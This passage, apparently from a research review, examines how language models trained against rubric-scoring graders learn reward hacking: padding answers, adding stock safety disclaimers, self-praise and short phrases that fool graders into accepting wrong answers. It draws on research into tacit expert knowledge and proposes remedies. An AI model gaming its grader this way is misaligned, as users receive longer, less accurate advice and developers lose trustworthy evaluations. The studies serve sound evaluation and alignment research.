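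A developer can then train the grader on the tricks that such a search finds. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that did this with short phrases that made a grader accept wrong answers. Doing so cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42. A fresh search still found phrases that fooled the retrained graders between 9% and 31% of the time, so one round of retraining isn't enough.

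Reading some of the policy's answers during training takes less work and catches the crudest tricks, as it did for Liu, Yu and colleagues. It is less likely to catch the grader giving false credit, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, where the answers looked reasonable but failed individual criteria. To find those errors, experts have to check each answer against each criterion, and the HealthBench physicians often disagreed about borderline criteria.

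Developers would also have to repeat these checks as the policy improves. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, against the grader that ignores padding, it lost only 0.02 points, which is within the noise. They then gave the same model more preliminary training, which raised its starting score from 0.67 to 0.76. When they trained it against the same grader again, it learned to pad and lost 0.09 points.

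## Studies of how much experts can put into words

Every remedy that relies on experts assumes they can say what makes an answer good. Philosophers, psychologists and education researchers examined that assumption long before anyone trained a language model on a rubric. They found that skilled people often can't explain their own judgements, but that adding up a few explicit factors can predict outcomes better than experts who look at the same factors and decide for themselves.

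### Tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made tacit knowledge a subject of study. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how they do it. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives a similar example for skills, noting that someone can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance.

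Polanyi's explanation is about attention. A cyclist relies on small sensations of tilt while attending to the road, and knows those sensations only through what they indicate. He argues that focusing wholly on one such detail destroys its meaning, because its meaning lies in how it relates to the whole. If he is right, rubrics have a built-in problem, because they have the grader check details one at a time, apart from the rest of the answer. For example, a criterion that rewards brevity gives the same credit to a reply that is short because the patient has to act at once and to one that is short because the writer forgot half of what mattered.

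Polanyi also described a partial way round the difficulty. Police can show pictures of noses, mouths and other features to a witness who can't describe a face, and the witness can pick out the ones that match. Experts who can't describe a good answer may likewise be able to choose one.

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the word "tacit" lumps together different things, only some of which are hard to write down. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

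| Kind | What it is | Would more writing capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Things people could describe if someone made the effort | Yes, given time and the right questions |
| Somatic | Things the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle | Hardly, but it matters little for grading text |
| Collective | Knowledge that belongs to a society, such as the rules of language | Only in part, because the rules depend on context and change |

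Relational knowledge can look mysterious until somebody identifies it. In a 1974 study, Collins followed British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using published articles alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. One obstacle was that certain electrical leads had to be short. Some of the people who had built working lasers didn't know this mattered, so they couldn't have mentioned it. Once somebody knew, it could be written down in one sentence. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins calls relational knowledge the key to telling the three kinds apart.

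Collective knowledge is harder to write down. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding in traffic also takes a sense of what other road users expect, which differs between cities. Giving medical advice similarly takes a sense of how much bad news to give at once, or when a patient's "I'm fine" means the opposite. An expert can write a rubric for a single conversation, but no list covers every conversation, and the conventions change.

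*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes that this knowledge belongs to a group, arguing that Collins confuses collective facts with facts about social interaction. If individuals pick up such knowledge from many particular interactions, a language model might learn much of it from written records of those interactions, and the rubric wouldn't have to supply that part. A weaker model would presumably have learned less.

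### Turning experts' knowledge into rules

AI researchers ran into the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that reason with rules obtained from specialists. Interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules was so slow that Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck.

MYCIN, a well-documented Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, used several hundred if-then rules. Its builders asked specialists to state their rules, then ran the program on cases, had the specialists criticise its conclusions, and corrected the rules that had caused errors.

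MYCIN's rules worked in a test that Yu and colleagues published in 1979. Eight specialists assessed treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had recommended them. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations, and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those from each of five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

William Clancey then tried to teach medical students with the same rules and found that the specialists had left a lot out. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A student who knows only the rule can't judge when an infection is dangerous enough to justify breaking it.

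MYCIN could apply the rule without being given the reason for it, and a weak grader is in the same position. The policy is more like the students, because developers want it to learn something that applies to new cases. It has less to learn from than the students did, because it is never shown the rule and must infer from its scores what earned the points.

### Reasons that people get wrong

People also give confident reasons that are false. Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly, virtually everyone denied that position had affected their choice.

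Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people explain a judgement, they work out what would plausibly cause it rather than remembering what did. Their paper describes an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this idea. Students read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five things in the file, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The students rated her on four qualities and said how much each of the five things had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what the influences would be.

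| Quality rated | Correlation between the students' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 |
| How much the student liked her | −0.31 |

The students were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades ought to count, but had no idea what had influenced their other three ratings. The outsiders did about as well as the students on all four, and their guesses for intelligence correlated at 0.98 with the real effects.

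If experts behave like these students, a specialist asked for criteria may write down what the profession generally believes about good answers, which an outsider could learn from textbooks. This may partly explain why, in the training runs by Gunjal and colleagues, criteria written by physicians did no better than criteria a model wrote from a good answer.

The studies have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. The results also don't rule out that people could report accurately if, for example, someone alerted them beforehand and trained them to pay attention. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the position of the stockings in the stocking study is a cause of the decision process, not part of it, so failing to report it doesn't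 show that people are bad at observing how they decide.

A criterion can be useful in a rubric even if it didn't influence the expert's own judgment. A good rubric should leave out the shoppers' position bias. A shopper who explains the choice by the knit and the weave is wrong about why they made it, but has still named sensible things to check in stockings. Misreporting does damage when experts respond to something that matters without knowing it, as with the laser leads.

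### Formulas that outperform the experts they imitate

Other psychologists worked from experts' decisions rather than their explanations. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. The clinicians saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Many believed that this required interpreting each score in light of the others.

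For each clinician, Goldberg then fitted a formula that multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that clinician's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. On average, the clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

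It seems odd that an imitation could be better than the original. Goldberg explains it with an equation for the accuracy of a judge,

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

while the accuracy of the judge's formula is just

$$r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e$$

Here *R*ₑ (0.46 in this study) is how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and *G* (0.68 on average) is how closely the judge's formula agrees with that best sum. *R*ₛ (0.77) is how well the formula reproduces the judge's own ratings. *C* (0.08) is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, so it measures whether the judge knows something a weighted sum can't express.

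The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Straying from the formula reduces a clinician's accuracy to 0.77 of that, or 0.24. Some of the straying is in useful directions, which adds back 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05, so the clinicians did have some knowledge that the formula missed. But their departures from their own policy lowered accuracy by 0.07, more than this knowledge added. Tired or distracted people rate the same patient differently on different days, while a formula gives the same rating each time.

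Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings also removes much of this noise and keeps the useful departures that the clinicians share. The average reached 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to the patients' actual diagnoses could have reached 0.46.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asked whether the experts' weights matter at all. He put every factor on a common scale, set its direction so that higher values predicted a higher outcome, and gave all the factors the same weight. The table shows correlations with the real outcome. The last column is for a formula fitted to real outcomes and tested on new cases.

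| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (29 clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (80 graduate students in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (41 graduate students in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of students (an admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

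Equal weights beat both the judges and the formulas fitted to them every time. Even random weights with the right signs did about as well as the weights derived from judges. Dawes explains that changing the weights usually changes the ranking very little. If two factors are unrelated, a sum that counts the first twice still has a correlation of 0.80 with a sum that counts the second twice. Developers therefore needn't worry much if experts can't say how many points each criterion deserves. The rubric experiments fit this, since Gunjal and colleagues' policy did no worse without the labels that marked some criteria as more important.

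Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find into a judgment. His best example is a study by Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Specialists examined biopsies, recorded a set of features for each, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did predict survival. With a rubric, experts similarly name the features and arithmetic combines them.

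These results support rubrics less strongly than they first appear to. Two of the four groups in the table were students, and the admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 applicants. In most of the studies, researchers chose the factors in advance, so the judges didn't have to work out what to look for. The judges in the biopsy study did have to, but Einhorn's formula took its weights from survival times, which nobody writing a rubric would have.

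How the factors are measured can also decide the result. In a study by Libby, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their formulas 72%, the only published case Dawes knew of in which the experts did better. Goldberg rescaled the ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and reanalysed the data. This time, 72% of the formulas beat their loan officers.

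A psychiatric patient's questionnaire also doesn't change because a formula weights one scale heavily, whereas a policy's answers do change to earn points.

### Fitted formulas and written rules

Goldberg's formulas also required clinicians only to rate patients, whereas a rubric's author has to put their policy into words, and could fail to do so even if the policy is good. The closest equivalent of Goldberg's formulas in language-model training is an ordinary reward model fitted to experts' choices, because it too learns from verdicts without explanations.

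Researchers have compared people's stated policies with formulas fitted to their decisions. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) found that fitted formulas reproduced people's judgements more accurately than their stated weights did. But when a stated policy was essentially a simple weighted sum, its predictions correlated highly with those of the fitted formula. Policies that simple may be the easiest to write down.

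In *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, Beckstead (2007) questions some of the evidence for the accepted view that people have poor insight into how they make judgments and claim to use more information than they do. He thinks this evidence is a statistical artefact, because researchers often count a factor as used only if its weight is statistically significant, and a real influence can easily fail that test when there are few cases. In one study, seven livestock judges appeared to use about ten of 11 features when they rated 128 descriptions of pigs, but only about one when each made 16 ratings from photographs. Yet many of the features were more strongly related to the photograph ratings than to the description ratings.

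People are also better at recognising their policy than at describing it. In two studies, Reilly and Doherty showed students tables of weights fitted to several people's decisions and asked them to find their own. Seven of 11 students succeeded in the first study and 35 of 77 in the second. In a later experiment, doctors could also pick out their own prescribing policies about ten months after making the decisions. Beckstead warns that the tables may have made this too easy, because factors below the significance threshold appeared as zeros and many students searched for those zeros. If the finding holds, experts could check a rubric better than they could write one, so a developer could first fit a draft to their verdicts and then ask them to check it.

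### Marking essays with and without criteria

Essays usually have no later outcome, like a diagnosis or a survival time, to show which marker was right, so researchers mostly measure whether markers agree. Markers who are given no criteria can disagree widely. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers from six fields, including teachers, lawyers and business executives, sort 300 student essays into nine grades using whatever standards they liked. Every essay received at least five different grades, and 101 received all nine.

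Some of the disagreement was systematic. The readers fell into five groups, which gave most weight to ideas, organisation, style, mechanics such as spelling, or wording. Diederich later turned these qualities into one of the earliest essay rubrics, whose headings came from studying readers' grades and their comments on the essays.

*The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007) reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make marking more consistent, especially when they score separate qualities, suit the particular task, and come with sample answers and training for the markers. Using a rubric didn't by itself make the marks a valid measure of what they were meant to assess. If a rubric overlooks originality, two markers who follow it will agree with each other but both misjudge an original essay.

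Universities adopted written criteria partly because they believed that stating a standard explicitly makes it accessible to everyone, as *Mark My Words* describes. Bloxham is sceptical of this belief in *Investigating assessment judgement in higher education*. She summarises the research as showing that markers make little use of written standards, tend to judge work as a whole, and have to interpret the statements for themselves. Statements general enough to cover every essay also hide differences in what markers mean by them. This criticism applies less to a rubric that names one dose for one patient.

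Royce Sadler, an Australian researcher on assessment, raises a deeper objection to preset criteria in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009). Markers sometimes find a piece of work brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or not very good although it does well on all of them. Sadler argues that markers draw on a large pool of possible criteria, and that different ones stand out in different pieces of work. Any list made in advance includes only some of that pool, so a marker who notices something important that isn't on the list must either ignore it or break the rules.

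When a marker's total conflicts with their overall verdict, Dawes would probably tell them to trust the total, and Sadler would say to trust the verdict. The evidence for Dawes's view comes mainly from tasks with an independent outcome, which the total predicted more accurately than the overall judgement did. With an essay or a research plan, informed judgement is most of what "good" means, so a total that conflicts with it can't be shown to be better by predicting a separate outcome. Dawes's admissions study falls in between, because its outcome was an average of faculty members' overall ratings. Adding up three numbers predicted that average better than the committee had. A simple sum may therefore match a pooled expert verdict better than one group's verdict does, at least when the factors are relevant.

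Some questions about a medical answer are factual, such as whether 780 mEq of bicarbonate harms a patient, and others are matters of judgement, such as whether an explanation is kind enough, or detailed enough for its reader.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Comparative judgement avoids written criteria. As No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* explains, the traditional method is to look at one piece of writing and decide which category of a rubric it belongs in. In comparative judgement, a judge sees two pieces and says which is better. A statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. In the usual version, if two essays have qualities *a* and *b*, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

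$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Judges choose an essay that is one unit better than another about 73% of the time, and one that is two units better 88%. The model then finds the quality scores that best fit all the judges' choices. Judges can use knowledge they have never put into words, as Polanyi's witnesses do.

In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon report results from their employer, No More Marking, which sells such assessments to schools. When judging children's creative writing, two human judges choose the same piece about 85% of the time, while AI and human judges agree 82–83% of the time. If there were one shared view of which piece is better, and all judges departed from it independently, human judges would depart from it about 8% of the time and AI judges about 11%.

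The assumption of independence is doubtful for the AI judges, which may all make the same mistakes. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge this risk, noting that a judge that only measured length would be perfectly consistent. They have humans make about 10% of the judgements, so that two people see every piece. When Christodoulou reviewed the largest disagreements, most came from a person pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

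She also reports that she tried to think of ways to trick the AI judges and found none. This is weak evidence about what would happen in training, because policies have found tricks that no researcher predicted. The AI judges were grading writing by schoolchildren, who presumably write less well than the models do, so the figures don't show whether a model can compare answers that are better than its own.

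University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), a study of older students, gave a less encouraging result. Three frontier models graded over 750 undergraduate essays and matched the human degree class only about half the time. They often misjudged the best and worst work. The two studies' agreement rates aren't comparable, because guessing would get half of two-way choices right but far fewer degree classes. But the errors on the best essays are worrying for anyone who wants a model to recognise work better than any it has seen.

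Comparative judgement can't help a grader that lacks the knowledge to compare, as with the two bicarbonate answers, so it is better suited to collecting experts' verdicts than to replacing a weak grader's rubric. In *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job*, Auriel recommends collecting both practitioners' own rubrics and Elo scores, which are ratings calculated from wins and losses. This is a practitioner's opinion rather than an experimental result, but collecting both would let a developer see where the rubrics and scores disagree.

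### Criteria that change during grading

Experts don't always have their criteria ready before they see answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues built a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. It suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and picks the checks that best match those marks. Nine industry practitioners tried it.

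The practitioners changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added criteria after seeing kinds of failure they hadn't thought of, and reinterpreted existing ones after seeing what the model produced. People need criteria to grade outputs while they are still discovering those criteria through grading.

Nine people and one tool are too few to show how common this is, and the participants were software practitioners checking outputs, not physicians writing rubrics. The finding does agree with the experience of MYCIN's builders, who also found missing rules by looking at the program's mistakes. Drift isn't always an improvement. A person who loosens a criterion because the model keeps failing it may have realised the criterion was unreasonable, or may just have got used to poor work.

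In rubric training, experts should therefore grade some answers before they settle the criteria, as Mehta and colleagues' experts did. They should keep grading as the policy changes, because it may later fail in ways that no earlier answer could have brought to mind.

### What a rubric can carry

These studies suggest that experts can put facts, thresholds, known mistakes and a list of things to look for into a rubric. They can also write down much of what Collins calls relational knowledge, as long as they see enough concrete answers to notice what they had left out. They can be vague about how to weight the criteria without much harm.

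Reasons and exceptions are harder to include in a rubric. The criterion "Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours" works for the patient in the bicarbonate example, as the tetracycline rule works for most children. A physician who knows why the number is low could also judge an unusual plan that gives more bicarbonate under close monitoring. A grader following the rubric would mark that plan down. The rubric's author could add the exception, but only after seeing or imagining such a plan.

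A rubric also does a poor job of capturing how the parts of an answer fit together. A criterion can require that an answer be coherent or suit the reader, but the grader still has to judge whether it does. This loss may be larger for research plans than for the cases Goldberg's clinicians judged, where knowledge that a sum couldn't express added only about 0.05. The clinicians were reading 11 numbers, and a research plan has far more ways for one part to change the meaning of another.

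Developers could measure how much of this knowledge experts can state but haven't written down. They could have experts compare pairs of answers without a rubric, find the pairs where the rubric gives the other answer a higher total, and ask the experts to explain their choices. The developers would turn each explanation into a new criterion and test it on fresh answers. Disagreements that disappear came from knowledge that nobody had written down. Any that remain after several rounds come from either noise or knowledge that the experts can use but can't state. Having more experts judge the same pairs would reveal the noise.

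## Comparisons of rubric scores with judgements made without the rubric

Judges who haven't seen a rubric can reveal what it leaves out, which comparing two graders that share the rubric can't do. If a rubric captures what makes an answer good, these judges should usually prefer the answers that score higher on it, even after a model has trained on those scores. Experts would be the best judges, but researchers have mostly used frontier language models.

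### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained on medical questions using GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two graders. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

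On 432 prompts, judging with the rubric and judging without it both produced a clear winner by majority vote. The winners differed on 312 of these prompts, and in 304 of those cases the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. False credit from the training grader can't explain this reversal, because the frontier judges applied the rubric themselves. They judged that the trained model's answers met more of the criteria but were worse overall.

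The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, lowered the overall rating more than training with GPT-OSS-120B. On medical questions, the rating fell by about 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini and about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively. Even in the science run with the stronger grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

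### Points for inclusion

To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the grader must check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about faults, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. About half of the weight was for stating a specific fact. Only 3.6% was for criteria that require the grader to check whether the answer's claims are true.

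During training, the importance-weighted share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can attach to almost any medical answer, improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Under such a rubric, an extra sentence may earn points and rarely loses any. An expert can list what a good answer should contain, but answers can be misleading or long-winded in too many ways to list. Arunkumar and colleagues' policies learned to pad their explanations for the same reason.

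The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. When successive versions of the policy answered the same prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Meeting the fault criteria was unrelated to length. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each setting, and they did not train one on rebalanced rubrics, which would have tested the explanation directly.

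The *share* of claims that were false had almost no relation to how many inclusion criteria an answer met (−0.01), so the longer answers may have contained more mistakes mainly because they made more claims. Whether this makes an answer worse depends partly on what the reader wants, but the judges' instructions favoured shorter answers. An answer with five or more false claims got the lowest mark for correctness, however many true claims it contained. Mahmoud and colleagues also told the judges to rank a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter one with none. The judges had no rubric for the question, but they did have these general criteria, and different criteria might have produced a smaller reversal.

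The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench questions. Among the 718 prompts with a clear winner under both methods, the original model won 57% when judged without the rubric, and its average rating was 0.24 points higher. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to HealthBench's rubrics, which give faults 22.5% of the weight. That can't explain the ratings made without a rubric, because the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them. A simpler explanation is that the policy's answers lengthened less on these questions than on the others, from about 2,100 characters to 3,400.

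Training on rubrics doesn't always produce a reversal. Human experts usually preferred the trained model's plans in Goel and colleagues' study, where a strict word limit made padding difficult. Frontier models agreed only moderately with those experts, so the medical result needs confirmation from physicians.

### Easy points and the decision that matters

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medicine and traced it to how the reward adds up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with Doubao-mini as the grader. They didn't compare the two models' abilities, but the grader was probably stronger.

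DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the policy on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The detailed criteria for each question measure *coverage*. A smaller set, written by physicians and kept out of training, measures *appropriateness*, or whether the answer gets the main decision right for this person. One criterion in this set is whether an emergency referral is clear.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In one test, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in text.

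The size of the fall in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, but 8 points with Doubao-lite, a relative of the training grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts agree with physicians' nearly as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65 on a balanced scale).

Judges without a rubric agreed about medicine but not about everything else. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and cases where the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

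| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges gave nearly opposite verdicts on the same answers. Those answers had become more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek apparently gave the extra material more weight than the added length. A verdict given without a rubric depends on how the judge weighs different qualities, so it isn't a neutral standard for testing rubrics.

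The paper's explanation for the medical result is that a weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missed important one. For example, the full-dose answer to the bicarbonate question scored 7 points out of 22. Suppose it added: "A base deficit of 40 means severe acidosis, which calls for caution. Overcorrecting too fast is dangerous, and partial correction avoids this." The answer would gain 2 points for recognising the severity and 4 for the explanation, and it would no longer lose a point for failing to mention the risk. It would then score 14 while still recommending 780 mEq.

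Before training the model, the researchers looked for this incentive by editing its answers to 300 medical questions and grading them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, which is no larger than the effect of rewording the answer. A policy could therefore increase its reward by dropping the key advice and naming one more relevant item.

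### Grouping the criteria

The proposed repair, called protocol-level rubrics, makes related criteria count only when an answer meets all of them.

1. Before training, a language model sorts the question's criteria into two to five groups, each covering one part of the task, such as recognising an emergency or choosing tests.
2. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause. This names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.
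3. Each group gets the combined weight of its criteria, ignoring minus signs.
4. During training, the grader gives one yes-or-no verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted share of groups that pass.

Leaving the failure clauses aside, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{i \in g} q_i}{\sum_g W_g}$$

where *W* is a group's weight and *q* is 1 if the answer complies with a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the *q* values means that a single 0 makes the whole group worth nothing.

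In the bicarbonate rubric, one group could contain the formula and the use of the patient's data, with a weight of 8. The other five items, including the right dose, would form a second group with a weight of 15. The full-dose answer scores 8/23, or about 0.35, and the added sentences no longer raise its score because the dose is still wrong. The cautious answer used the right formula but ignored the patient's pH, so it loses the credit for both and scores 15/23, or about 0.65, compared with 0.86 when the items are summed.

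Grouping also changes how much reward the policy gains by improving on one criterion. Take a group of three equally weighted criteria that the policy meets independently of one another. If it meets the other two 90% of the time each, improving on the third adds 3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 2.43, times as much reward as it would under a sum. If it meets them only 10% of the time each, the same improvement adds 0.03 times as much. The reward therefore favours finishing a nearly complete part of the task over meeting scattered criteria.

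The table compares several ways of combining the same medical criteria. Figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Same sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Groups with the original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
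| Groups rewritten with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

Grouping the checklist items without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up the item scores caused some of the loss. But a grader that read the ordinary, ungrouped checklist and gave one overall score did as well as the full method. The same design did best in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. The improvement seems to come from no longer awarding points for each item separately. In science, however, only the rewritten groups helped much.

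*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that length isn't the cause of the loss in appropriateness, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. In another run, a strong KL penalty held answers to about 4,100 characters, and they scored 49.3 for appropriateness and 28.4 for coverage. That run had a third of the gain in coverage but only about a sixth of the loss in appropriateness, so length may matter more than the paper concludes.

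None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level, but imitation raised it above that level. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on a published set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score, brought appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about as high as under the grouped reward. This isn't a clean comparison, because stronger models may have written those answers and accuracy on a medical exam fell by 5.7 points. Still, choosing the best of six finished answers exploits a rubric's weak points much less than 300 steps of training to raise the rubric score.

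Grouping adds little expertise to a rubric. Clinicians know that good advice on drinking fluids can't make up for a missed emergency, and a flat list omits this. But in this study, a language model grouped the criteria and wrote the failure clauses. Clinicians could do that themselves, and asking them which requirements an answer must meet, however good the rest of it is, might reveal knowledge they hadn't thought to write down.

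Another rule, from *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), keeps the human weights for evaluation but directs training towards criteria that the current policy can learn from. This may speed up learning, but it doesn't add criteria for dangers the rubric omits.

### Adding criteria during training

Rubrics can also grow as a policy reveals new faults. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe one such fault, self-praise, in which an answer announces that its advice is the most relevant and the grader believes it. Few experts would think to forbid that in advance. Their method looks for new criteria at every training step:

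1. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt. A comparison model, either the original policy or the version from the previous step, writes eight more.
2. For each pair, OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. It may not add a criterion that isn't based on one of the two answers.
3. A second pass merges overlapping criteria, usually leaving about eight.
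4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's answers with the human-written and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the grader and the model proposing criteria were both stronger than the model in training.

Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training:

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{missing}} |w_j|$$

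The left side is the distance between the update a complete rubric would produce and the update the written rubric produces. The square root measures how sensitive the policy π is to changes in its parameters, and the last sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding true criteria shrinks that sum, which reduces the worst possible error.

The bound assumes that quality is a weighted sum of separate criteria, that the written weights are right, and that the grader applies them correctly. Sadler's objection to preset criteria applies to the first assumption, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum itself. The bound also doesn't cover cases where a new criterion is wrong.

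One of the paper's examples shows how that could happen. A question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. Rezaei and colleagues describe a desirable addition that the rubric omits, which is that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion rewarding that addition would train the policy to make a false claim. A chemist might notice the error, but no expert reviews the new criteria during training.

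The results include AlpacaEval, a test in which a model compares answers without a rubric for the question. Its adjusted win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

| Training reward | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Overall rating without a rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
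| Human-written rubrics plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Human-written rubrics plus new criteria, compared with the original policy | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Human-written rubrics plus new criteria, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

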